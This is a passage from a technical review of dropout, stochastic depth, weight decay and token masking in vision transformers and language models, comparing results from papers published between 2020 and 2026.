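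*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a second use for DropBlock, leaving it on at test time to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, as others do with ordinary dropout. For regularisation, some designers now use very little dropping. The network in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), which classifies scans of the retina, has batch normalisation after every convolution and a single SpatialDropout layer, with a drop rate of 0.25, after the last convolutional block. This is close to where Li's group recommended placing dropout in 2018.

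## Vision transformers and the timing of dropout, 2020 to 2026

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In each block, an attention layer passes information between patches, and then a small fully connected network processes each patch separately. A residual connection bypasses each of the two parts. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a network can classify images very well without convolutions if it is first trained on a large dataset.

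Vision transformers overfit easily on smaller datasets, so they need strong regularisation. Dropout should have been easier to use in them than in convolutional networks, because transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each example by its own mean and variance and stores no averages for test time. This avoids the mismatch that Xiang Li's group found between dropout and batch normalisation. Most designers nevertheless stopped dropping single units and used stochastic depth instead.

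### From dropout to stochastic depth

The original vision transformer used dropout at a rate of 0.1 and no stochastic depth when trained on ImageNet. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) instead trained their network, DeiT-B, with stochastic depth at a rate of 0.1 and no dropout. It reached 81.8% accuracy after training on ImageNet alone, compared with 77.9% for the original network of the same size. Much of that gain came from other changes, especially heavy data augmentation. Ross Wightman had already reached 79.35% with his timm library, which introduced stochastic depth to vision transformers.

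Touvron and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change to the recipe | Accuracy | After fine-tuning on larger images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 83.1% |
| Without stochastic depth | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Without random erasing | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Without repeated augmentation | 76.5% | 77.4% |
| With dropout | 81.3% | 83.1% |

(Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of the same image into training together.)

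Touvron and colleagues note that the network without stochastic depth did not train well, possibly because the other settings no longer suited it. Removing random erasing had the same effect. The collapse to 3.4% therefore does not measure how much stochastic depth contributes. The evidence against dropout is also weak. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, when repeated runs of the standard recipe varied by about 0.2, and the gap disappeared after fine-tuning.

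### Model size and dataset size

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, tested regularisation across several sizes of network and dataset. They trained each network with 28 combinations of settings: seven strengths of data augmentation, two of weight decay, and regularisation either on or off. When regularisation was on, they used both dropout at 0.1 and stochastic depth rising to 0.1 in the last block, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

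Almost any augmentation or regularisation helped on ImageNet-1k, the usual ImageNet dataset of 1.3 million images. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many, so the same amount of computation allowed 30 epochs instead of 300, and augmentation and regularisation both hurt all but the largest networks. Training for 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k made augmentation useful again for more of the networks, but dropout and stochastic depth still mostly hurt. Steiner and colleagues therefore recommend trying augmentation first.

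Regularisation at these rates could not make up for a shortage of data. When trained only on ImageNet-1k, the best ViT-L (307 million weights) reached 75.7% accuracy, below the 79.8% of the best ViT-B (86 million). After 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L reached 82.1% and ViT-B 80.4%. On a set of about 3,000 pet photographs, training from scratch was much less accurate than fine-tuning a pretrained network, however long the training ran and even with drop rates of up to 0.2.

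A year later, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, used much higher rates of stochastic depth. Their ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from vision transformers, including layer normalisation. Within each dataset, the rate of stochastic depth was the only training setting that they varied with the size of the network. ImageNet-22K is another name for ImageNet-21k, and the accuracies in the last column are after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K:

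| Network | Weights | Rate on ImageNet-1K | Accuracy | Rate on ImageNet-22K | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 0.1 | 82.1% | 0 | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 0.4 | 83.1% | 0 | 84.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 0.5 | 83.8% | 0.1 | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 0.5 | 84.3% | 0.1 | 86.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 350 million | not trained | – | 0.2 | 87.0% |

The rates rise with the size of the network and fall with the size of the dataset, as expected if stochastic depth mainly prevents overfitting. The networks trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1K and 90 on ImageNet-22K, so each image in the larger dataset also appeared less often during training. Fine-tuning ConvNeXt-L on larger images, after training on ImageNet-1K alone, used a rate of 0.95. If the rate rises linearly from block to block, training skips about 17 of the 36 blocks at each step.

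The designers settled on these rates, but the paper does not report the networks' accuracy at other rates, so the table does not show how much stochastic depth contributed. It does suggest that a rate of 0.1 was too low for the ViT-L in Steiner's study. The ConvNeXt paper cites an accuracy of 82.6% for a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-1K with a later recipe, about 7 points higher than Steiner's result.

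The best rate also depends on the length of training. In *Augmenting Convolutional networks with attention-based aggregation* (2021), which tested rates from 0.3 to 0.5 on a 120-block network, the network learned faster at the lower rates but its accuracy then levelled off, and higher rates gave better accuracy when training was long enough.

### Dropout and the direction of gradients

By 2023, typical drop rates for single units had fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 or zero, largely because datasets had grown. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, asked whether dropout could still be useful to a network that underfits its training data. (Zhuang Liu was also the first author of the ConvNeXt paper.)

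"Dropout Reduces Underfitting" (Liu et al., 2023) begins by comparing training runs of ViT-T, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with no dropout and with a drop rate of 0.1. The gradients were smaller with dropout, yet the weights ended up further from their initial values. One explanation is that the steps were shorter but pointed more consistently in one direction.

To check this, Liu and colleagues measured the distance between two gradients as

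½ × (1 − cosine of the angle between them).

The distance between two gradients is 0 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. The gradient direction variance is the average distance between pairs of gradients from different mini-batches. The gradient direction error is the average distance between a mini-batch gradient and the gradient for the whole training set, computed with dropout turned off.

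Suppose the whole training set gives the gradient (1, 0), and two mini-batches give (1, 1) and (1, −1). The variance is 0.5 and the error is about 0.15. Halving the difference between the mini-batch gradients, to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), lowers the variance to 0.2 and the error to about 0.05.

Dropout lowered both measures for roughly the first 1,000 updates, but after that it made the gradient error larger. Over the first 1,500 updates, dropout lowered the average error in ViT-T by 13.6% with AdamW (the usual optimiser for transformers), 9.3% with plain gradient descent and 6.7% with momentum. In Swin-F, a small transformer that computes attention within local windows, dropout reduced the error by 17.4% and stochastic depth by 18.7%. In ConvNeXt-F, a small ConvNeXt, stochastic depth reduced the error by 7.6%.

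This is surprising, because dropout adds randomness to each gradient, and Srivastava and colleagues had recommended high momentum to average out that noise. The 2023 paper explains the result as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Mini-batch gradients computed without dropout are correct on average but vary a lot with the choice of images. Dropout makes the gradients slightly wrong on average, because they come from thinned networks. But early in training it also reduces their variance so much that they end up closer to the gradient for the whole dataset.

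### Early dropout for networks that underfit

Early dropout uses dropout only at the start of training. By default, the drop rate falls linearly to zero over the first 50 epochs and stays there. Early stochastic depth drops whole blocks on the same schedule. Liu and colleagues count a network as underfitting if ordinary dropout throughout training makes it worse.

These are the accuracies on ImageNet, averaged over three runs. Mixer-S is a small network that mixes information between patches with fully connected layers instead of attention. "Constant" means a rate of 0.1 throughout training, and the longer recipe has 600 epochs instead of 300 and milder augmentation:

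| Network | Neither method | Constant dropout | Constant stochastic depth | Early dropout | Early stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% | 67.1% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| ConvNeXt-F | 76.1% | – | 75.5% | – | 76.3% |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 71.6% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| ViT-T, longer recipe | 76.3% | 71.5% | 75.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
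| ConvNeXt-F, longer recipe | 77.5% | – | 77.4% | – | 77.7% |
| Swin-F, longer recipe | 76.1% | 73.5% | 75.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Early dropping improved every network by 0.2 to 0.9 points and lowered its final training loss. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.14 points, so the gains for ConvNeXt-F could be chance, but chance does not easily explain the consistent gains in the other networks. The group also tried several early drop rates and reported the best, while the plain networks had no such setting to tune. With run-to-run variation this small, picking the luckiest of three to five rates would add only about 0.1 points.

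The table also helps explain why stochastic depth displaced dropout. At a constant rate of 0.1, dropout lowered ViT-T's accuracy by 6 points and stochastic depth by only 1.3. The two rates are not directly comparable, however, because vision transformers contain more dropout layers than blocks to skip, and 0.1 is the rate in every dropout layer but only the highest rate among the blocks.

With the longer recipe, ViT-T reached 76.7% accuracy with early dropout, compared with 74.7% when the drop rate fell gradually throughout training and 75.2% when it rose gradually. How the rate changed within the early phase made almost no difference, and the phase could last from 5 to 300 of the 600 epochs.

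The gradient explanation does not easily account for that wide range. At the recipe's batch size of 4,096, 1,000 updates take just over three epochs, so dropout stops making gradients more accurate early in a 50-epoch phase. The benefit must therefore come from the first few epochs or from something the measurement does not capture.

Other results fit the explanation better. Early dropout stopped helping when the batch size rose to 8,192. A larger batch already gives a gradient closer to that of the whole dataset, which leaves less error for dropout to remove. With the longer recipe, early dropout also raised ViT-S, the next size up, from 80.4% to 80.8%, but left ViT-B at 78.7%. ViT-B overfits, so fitting the training data better does not help it.

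Liu and colleagues also cannot fully explain why, during the early phase, the training loss is higher with dropout than without it, even when they switch dropout off to measure it. The loss drops below that of the plain network only after the phase ends. Early dropout therefore does not speed up training, but may lead it to a better solution. That solution is no less sensitive to small changes in the weights than the ordinary one, so the common idea that "flat" solutions generalise better does not explain the gain.

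### Why the gain does not depend on co-adaptation

Preventing co-adaptation should make the training data harder to fit. In the two-unit example, dropout moved the weights away from (1, −1) and raised the training error from 0 to 0.53. But early dropout lowers the training loss, so it cannot work mainly by preventing co-adaptation.

With early dropout, the network also trains with every unit present for the last 250 epochs of the default 300-epoch recipe, and nothing then stops units from coming to rely on one another. In the two-unit example, the training error has only one minimum, at (1, −1), so gradient descent would go there once dropout stopped, wherever the early phase had left the weights.

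A deep network has many minima, and early dropout might steer it towards one where units depend less on each other. The experiments did not measure this dependence, so they do not rule out that possibility. But the gradient explanation requires only that thinned networks give steadier update directions early in training. It also predicts the loss of benefit at large batch sizes, which the co-adaptation account gives no reason to expect.

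### Late stochastic depth for networks that overfit

For larger networks, Liu and colleagues did the reverse, training for 50 epochs without dropping anything and then using stochastic depth at a constant rate for the rest of training. They chose the rate that had worked best when stochastic depth was used throughout training, which was 0.4 for ViT-B and 0.2 for Mixer-B.

| Schedule for stochastic depth | ViT-B | Mixer-B |
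|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Constant throughout | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| Rising in a straight line | 82.1% | – |
| None for 50 epochs, then constant | 82.3% | 78.6% |

The first two rows give a better estimate of what stochastic depth contributes to a vision transformer than the collapse in the DeiT experiment does. Stochastic depth raised the accuracy of ViT-B by 4.6 points while the training loss rose from 2.26 to 2.82, the usual pattern for a regulariser. Waiting 50 epochs before applying it added another 0.7 points, but increasing the drop rate gradually, as earlier researchers had done, gave most of the same gain.

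The schedules that Mignacco and Mori later derived for their small model begin without dropout, which is consistent with late stochastic depth but not with early dropout.

Liu and colleagues could not find settings at which the method significantly improved ConvNeXt-B or Swin-B. They suggested that the assumptions about images built into these designs might be the reason.

Some of the gains lasted when the networks learned a new task. On a segmentation dataset, ViT-T's score rose from 39.2 to 40.0 after early dropout, and ViT-B's from 44.3 to 45.7 after late stochastic depth. The object detection scores for ConvNeXt-F are not usable evidence, because all twelve figures, with and without early stochastic depth, are identical to those the ConvNeXt paper reported for two other networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. They are probably a copying error.

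### Timing and drop rates in recent vision work

The 2023 experiments covered only supervised training on images, and early dropout later failed to help language models. In vision, *Dropout Universality* (2026) compares schedules for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, with ten runs each and the same average drop rate of 0.1:

| Schedule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No dropout | 44.50% |
| Constant | 48.61% |
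| Early only | 49.01% |
| Falling in a straight line | 49.27% |

Concentrating dropout at the start of training also helped a little here, but the experiment is not a replication of the 2023 work. Constant dropout raised accuracy by 4 points, so the network was overfitting by the 2023 criterion, and the advice for such networks was to apply dropout late in training. The experiment did not test a late schedule. Its accuracies are also far below the 81% that wide residual networks reached on the same dataset in 2016, so the result may not hold for stronger training recipes.

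Many current vision networks first learn from images without labels. One method, DINO, trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on different views of an image. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) reports that removing stochastic depth from DINO made no difference to accuracy, which was 78.2% without it.

The largest model in *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025), the successor to DINOv2, has 6.7 billion weights. Its main training phase drew about 4.1 billion images from a collection that includes 1.7 billion curated ones, or fewer than three draws per image on average. Memorising individual images is therefore a much smaller danger than in 300 epochs of training on ImageNet. Long training still harmed segmentation, which got worse after about 200,000 updates while classification kept improving. *DINOv3* addresses this by adding a term to the loss that keeps the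 similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

Stochastic depth is still used when the DINOv3 method is applied to less data. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-L with this method for about 200 epochs on ImageNet-1k, using a standard stochastic depth rate of 0.3. Higher rates did not help consistently. They turned stochastic depth off when the network learned from a fixed, pretrained teacher instead of a copy of itself.

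Their main experiment resembles early stochastic depth without the randomness. The network starts with 4 layers and grows to 24 during training by copying some of its layers. With the best growth method, a simple classifier trained on the finished network's features reached 83.73% accuracy, compared with 83.40% for a network that had 24 layers from the start, and training took 14% less computation. The grown network also relied on its layers differently. Skipping one of the earliest layers disturbed the later ones more than in the ordinary network, while skipping many of the later layers disturbed them less.

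## Dropping units in language models, 2017 to 2026

A language model usually learns by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The first transformers, in 2017, used dropout throughout, but most of the largest models since GPT-3 have used none, because they are trained on each text about once and have little chance to overfit. Researchers became interested in dropout again when they began training on the same text many times, because available computation was growing faster than the supply of good writing.

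### Where dropout acts in a transformer

Transformer language models use the same kind of blocks as vision transformers, with tokens in place of patches. The small fully connected network after the attention layer is called the feed-forward layer. Designers can apply dropout to the attention weights, inside the feed-forward layer, or to the output of either layer just before the residual connection adds that output to the layer's input.

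For each token, the attention layer computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information to take from each of the other tokens. Suppose a token draws on three earlier ones with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the drop rate is 0.1. If dropout sets the middle weight to zero, inverted dropout divides the other two by 0.9, so the weights become about 0.56, 0 and 0.22. They now add up to 0.78, although each weight's average over all masks is unchanged. This kind of dropout cuts a link between two tokens rather than removing a unit. Each layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, so the lost information can often still arrive through another set.

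Dropout inside the feed-forward layer is the closest to the 2012 method because it removes hidden units. In a layer with 3,072 hidden units, a drop rate of 0.1 removes about 307 for each token.

On the residual branch, dropout removes single numbers from a layer's output, whereas stochastic depth removes the whole output at once.

### Why single-pass training needs little dropout

Drop rates in language models fell from up to 0.3 in the 2017 transformer to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and LLaMA's developers later reported no dropout (Liu, Bauer and Manning, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) also lists GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla and Gopher as models without dropout, and reports that most models with more than 10 billion weights did not use it.

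In single-pass training, each batch contains text the model has not seen before, so the gradient of the training error equals, on average, the gradient of the error on new data. A coincidence in one batch rarely recurs in the next, so fitting it does not reduce the error on later batches.

In the two-unit example, unit 2's noise might match unit 1's in one batch but not in later batches. Gradient descent would then directly minimise the error on new data and settle near the best weights, (1/2, 0), without a regulariser. Dropout would have no harmful dependence to prevent, so it would only shrink the useful unit's weight and raise the error.

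In practice, web text contains duplicates, and developers deliberately repeat some high-quality sources, as Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Still, the argument agrees with the 2014 experiments on MNIST, in which dropout helped less once the training set was large.

### A direct test in 2025

Developers of large models had mostly stopped using dropout without publishing a comparison of models trained with and without it. Houjun Liu and colleagues made that comparison for three networks. They trained BERT, which learns to fill in words hidden from a passage, on a 10-billion-token sample of web pages. They also trained two sizes of Pythia, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, to predict the next token. They applied dropout to both the attention and feed-forward layers.

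BERT trained with drop rates of 0 and 0.1, and Pythia with 0 and 0.3. The networks without dropout did better on every measure:

| Measure | Network | Result without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | All | Lower |
| BLiMP, picking the grammatical sentence of a nearly identical pair | Pythia | Higher score |
| SQuAD, answering questions about a passage | BERT | Higher score |
| MNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another | BERT | Marginally higher score |

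The paper presents these results as curves, not a table of scores. A further test on the larger Pythia, averaged over three runs, added a drop rate of 0.15. The loss at 0.15 was closer to the loss without dropout than the loss at 0.3 was, but training was still slower and less stable.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT for SQuAD and MNLI on small labelled datasets for two or three epochs. They used dropout in every network at this stage, at 0.1 for SQuAD and 0.15 for MNLI. The networks pretrained without dropout therefore had to adjust to it during fine-tuning, but they still performed better than the others.

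The main limitation is scale. The largest network had 1.4 billion weights, and its batches held only four sequences of 2,048 tokens, while public training recipes for models of similar size use hundreds. The length of training is also unclear, because the paper gives 1.5 million steps in one place and about 220,000 in another. Even the larger figure amounts to about 12 billion tokens for the 1.4-billion-weight network, or 9 per weight, compared with 20 under a common rule of thumb. Anything that slows learning does the most harm while a network is still improving quickly, so dropout might do less harm in a longer run. Houjun Liu's group argue that their conclusion should extend to larger models because it held for both kinds of network and across a ninefold range of sizes. This is plausible because the argument about fresh data does not depend on size, but the experiments do not test it.

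Language models can overfit even when their training text never repeats. A model trained only on passages of a certain length may do badly on longer ones, and more passages of the same length would not fix this. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) compares weight decay with dropout placed before the normalisation steps or before the linear layers, in models with 400 million weights. Even the best model trained with weight decay overfitted badly when training continued for longer. Dropout may therefore be useful in models that must handle long texts, whether or not their training data repeat.

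### Early dropout in language models

The same study tested early dropout, which had lowered the training loss of small vision transformers. Dropout stayed on for the first 35% of Pythia's training and then stopped abruptly, and the results were worse than with no dropout.

This result is a setback for early dropout. Pythia underfits by the definition Zhuang Liu's group used, because ordinary dropout made it perform worse, and its small batches of 4 to 32 sequences should have left plenty of gradient noise for early dropout to reduce.

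But the language-model test was less thorough than the vision experiments. The vision group tried several drop rates for each network and reported the best one, whereas Pythia was tested with only one schedule. A rate that suits one kind of network may be too high for another. The length of the early phase is a less likely cause, since a wide range of lengths had worked in vision.

Repeated data may also matter here. An image classifier that trains for 300 epochs sees every image again after the early phase ends, so it can make up for whatever it learned poorly while units were missing. A language model in single-pass training is never trained again on the first 35% of its text. Testing this explanation would require running early dropout on the same language model with and without repeated data, which nobody has yet done.

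### Editing facts and the co-adaptation hypothesis

Houjun Liu's group also asked whether dropout changes how a model stores facts. They reasoned that if dropout keeps features from relying on one another, a model might build several independent routes to the same fact. Changing that fact in the model would then mean altering every route.

To test this, they took facts such as a person's place of birth, each expressed in several phrasings, and swapped the answers around. They then used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT, to try to make BERT give the new answers. MEND trains a small helper network that converts the gradient for a desired answer into a targeted change of the weights. ReFT adjusts the activations at certain positions and leaves the weights unchanged. For both methods, they checked whether the edit carried over to phrasings it had not been trained on.

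MEND worked better on the model trained without dropout if pretraining had gone on long enough, and the difference was consistent over five runs. ReFT showed no significant difference. The group suggest that ReFT edits separate directions in the activations, so the distance between the stored copies matters less.

This is the only language-model study here designed to test a consequence of co-adaptation, and the test is indirect because it did not count copies of a fact or measure whether units depended on one another. A model without dropout also had a lower loss, and a better-trained model may be easier to edit for that reason alone. The ReFT result does not help decide between these explanations, because a method unaffected by the number of copies would show no difference either way.

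### The reversal under repeated data

The argument against dropout no longer applies when a model is trained on the same text many times. The gradient of the training error then reflects coincidences in a fixed dataset, and every epoch reinforces weights that exploit them.

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), published when few large models used dropout, tested dropout, drop-path, label smoothing and weight decay on language models that got worse after too many epochs. Dropout alone was highly effective, and adding the other methods gave no further benefit. Weight decay sometimes made training unstable. Leaving dropout off at first and switching it on later gave the best results early in training. This schedule resembles late stochastic depth in vision. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found that the effect of dropping whole layers likewise depended on whether the training data was repeated.

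In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 600 million weights on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without dropout, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 epochs, and scores on practical tests began to fall after about 30,000 steps.

The tests covered common sense, science questions and, in the case of Lambada, guessing the last word of a passage. These are the average accuracies, with Lambada also shown separately:

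| Training method | All six tests | Lambada | Other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83% | 44.05% | 47.38% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% | 50.82% | 49.77% |
| Feed-forward dropout, rate 0.1 | 51.30% | 56.63% | 50.23% |

Dropout in the feed-forward layers raised the average score on the six tests by 4.5 percentage points, and stronger weight decay raised it by 3.1. But Lambada accounts for nearly half of the gain from dropout. On the other five tests, dropout's average lead over weight decay shrinks from 1.35 points to less than half a point. Part of the gains over standard training may also come from the length of the run, because a standard model would have scored higher if training had stopped before its scores began to fall.

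A feed-forward drop rate of 0.3 also worked well, while 0.5 was too high. An attention dropout rate of only 0.1 kept the held-out loss from rising but brought no significant improvement on the tests. A steady held-out loss is therefore not enough to show that a regulariser has made a model more capable.

Researchers now sometimes set dropout according to the number of training epochs. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) used attention dropout of 0.1 to limit overfitting in models with 130 million weights trained for ten epochs, but none in models with 350 million weights trained for one epoch on a much larger dataset.

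### Dropout after tuning weight decay

Gao's group never combined dropout with stronger weight decay. The highest decay they tried was 0.5, and accuracy was still improving at that value. Other researchers have since found that the best weight decay for repeated data can be several times higher.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the lowest loss from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together. The best decay was 0.8 for 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models were consistently better.

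In AdamW, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps with a decay of 0.1, and in about 220 steps with a decay of 3.2. A weight can stay large only if its gradients keep pushing it in the same direction.

Later studies support stronger weight decay when training data is repeated. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula with a coefficient for the loss added by overfitting. A weight decay of 1.0 reduced that coefficient by about 70%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best weight decay rose with the number of epochs, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million weights. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in *To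 Repeat or Not To Repeat* that weight decay adds nothing to dropout. One possible reason for the difference is that Kim's group retuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each weight decay value, which can prevent the instability seen in 2023.

The most direct evidence on whether dropout still helps a model that already has the right weight decay comes from qlabs-eng's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public benchmark in which anyone can compete for the lowest loss after training on 100 million tokens. Its organisers, Q Labs, built the starting entry in February 2026 by following Kim's recipe. They report that dropout improved results on top of heavy weight decay. They settled on a drop rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 1.6 for a model with 2.7 billion weights, which reached a loss of 3.402. They published no figure for the same model without dropout, so the size of the benefit is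 unknown.

The benchmark can be used to test the idea that dropout works by averaging many networks. Q Labs trained eight copies of the starting model, each with dropout, and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.264. The gain should have been much smaller if dropout already provided most of the benefit of an ensemble. Kim's group likewise found that combining three separately trained models, with 300 million weights each, gave a lower loss than they predicted for a single, infinitely large model.

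Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, provide evidence on whether dropout can make strong weight decay unnecessary. They trained on 100 million tokens and used dropout at 0.1 in every run. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a tuned number of epochs, a model with 257 million weights had a loss of 3.88. When they also tuned the weight decay and learning rate, the loss fell to 3.42, which lowered perplexity from about 48 to 31.

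Dropout at 0.1 was not enough by itself in this setting. The improvement can't be attributed to weight decay alone, since the tuned run also had a learning rate five times higher and twice as many epochs. Dropout was on throughout, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it.

The best weight decay also depends on how scarce the data are. For their largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, Xu's group found that the best value fell from 3.2 with 100 million tokens to 0.8 with 400 million. Their smallest model, with 72 million weights, needed only the customary 0.1 with 400 million tokens. So the factor of 30 applies to models with far more weights than training tokens, not to repeated data in general.

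### Small batches and reshuffled documents

Smaller batches, like weight decay and dropout, can limit overfitting on repeated text. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1 billion tokens and tuned the other settings separately for each batch size. The lowest loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and this noise most likely helps by making the training text harder to memorise. Batches smaller than 64 gave worse results, because the extra updates eventually led to more overfitting.

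Weight decay mattered less near the best batch size. A decay of 0.3, chosen after one epoch, was still the best after 20 epochs, when the model stopped improving. Tuning the decay remained important with batches of 512.

Min also varied how the text was presented. Training examples usually consist of several documents joined together and cut to a fixed length. The losses above came from keeping the same examples and shuffling their order each epoch. Joining the documents in new combinations each epoch lowered the loss further, to 3.064 with large batches and, by a smaller amount, to 2.971 with small ones.

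These methods evidently overlap, since each one helps less when another is already in use. This makes dropout harder to evaluate, because a study that adds it to training with large batches, weak weight decay and fixed examples will probably find a bigger benefit than one that adds it after all of these have been tuned.

### Masking tokens instead of units

Several recent methods called "token dropout" mask whole tokens in the input, usually by replacing them with a special marker, so all information about those words is missing from every layer. Ordinary dropout removes some of the numbers that represent each token inside the network, so part of the information about every token remains. Dropout and cutout differ in a similar way in image classifiers.

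The 2012 explanation requires that a hidden unit lose other units it relies on, but masking leaves every hidden unit in place. Masking does discourage the network from relying on exact combinations of words. If a memorised continuation depends on ten particular words and training masks 15% of the input at random, all ten are present only about 20% of the time, whereas a clue that depends on one word is present 85% of the time. This is the argument Lengerich's group made about interactions between inputs, applied to text.

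Interest in masking grew out of diffusion language models, which learn to restore text after a random share of its tokens has been removed. These models had seemed to learn more from limited data than standard models did. To test masking separately from the rest of the method, Gao's group trained a standard model to predict the next token from masked inputs. Its average accuracy was 47.93%, compared with 48.08% for the diffusion model and 46.83% for standard training. (The paper prints 47.98% for the masked model, but the six scores average 47.93%.) Masking therefore explained nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, though feed-forward dropout and stronger weight decay both gave larger gains.

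Xu's group found that much of the reported advantage of diffusion models came from comparing them with poorly regularised standard models. At 257 million weights, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the standard model. With strong weight decay in both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the standard model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the true loss, so the two are best regarded as about equal.

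Masking still helped after this tuning. In the group's method, the model processes each text twice, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens masked, and the loss on the masked copy counts for 40% as much. At 1.4 billion weights, this lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317, which is a drop of about 3% in perplexity. For the smallest model, the loss fell by only about 0.006. Every run already used dropout at 0.1 and tuned weight decay, so masking must do something that those two did not do at these settings. The group estimate that masking helped about as much as having 30% more text.

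The largest improvement on practical tests was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 55.3%. This gain is less convincing because the model without masking scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Most of the other changes were small.

### Which tokens to disturb

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared masking with other ways of altering the training text. Their model had 150 million weights and trained on only 75 million tokens. These are the lowest losses on held-out text:

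| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Predict half of the texts backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Replace 5%, predict half backwards, and sometimes predict a later token | 3.805 | 68 |

Random replacement did better than masking at the same rate. Chen's group suggest that a wrong word is harder to handle than an obvious gap because the model must detect the error from context. The special marker also never appears in normal use. The result is similar to the 2014 finding that multiplying activations by random numbers worked at least as well as removing them.

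Adding more noise did not always help. Replacing 15% of the tokens and sometimes training the model to predict a later token gave a loss of 3.995, barely lower than training on unaltered text. The loss fell to 3.909 once the learning rate was reduced at the end of training.

These gains are probably larger than a well-tuned model would show. The weight decay was 0.033, while Kim's group had found that 0.8 worked best for a model of the same size trained on somewhat more text. Xu's improvement of 0.03 from masking is a better guide to the gain that remains after tuning, because it was measured with strong weight decay in place, though in a different model.

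Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, tried to choose the tokens more carefully. They continued training existing models on a mixture of general text and a small set of mathematical texts, with the mathematical texts repeated about 90 times for the smallest model. As training continued, the models stayed good at predicting easy tokens but got worse at hard ones. Their method, EntroDrop, therefore masks only tokens from the easier half and raises the masking rate gradually. It does not mask the general text.

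The table gives average scores on mathematics and on general tests, for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights:

| Method | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 8B | General, 0.6B | General, 1.7B | General, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 44.52 | 54.06 | 50.64 | 52.84 | 64.69 | 75.60 |
| Weight decay | 44.74 | 54.48 | 51.58 | 52.40 | 64.79 | 74.58 |
| Dropout on hidden units | 45.00 | 54.06 | 51.40 | 51.38 | 64.96 | 74.74 |
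| Random token masking | 44.78 | 54.06 | 51.14 | 52.42 | 64.98 | 74.44 |
| EntroDrop | 45.54 | 55.02 | 51.76 | 53.34 | 65.09 | 75.48 |

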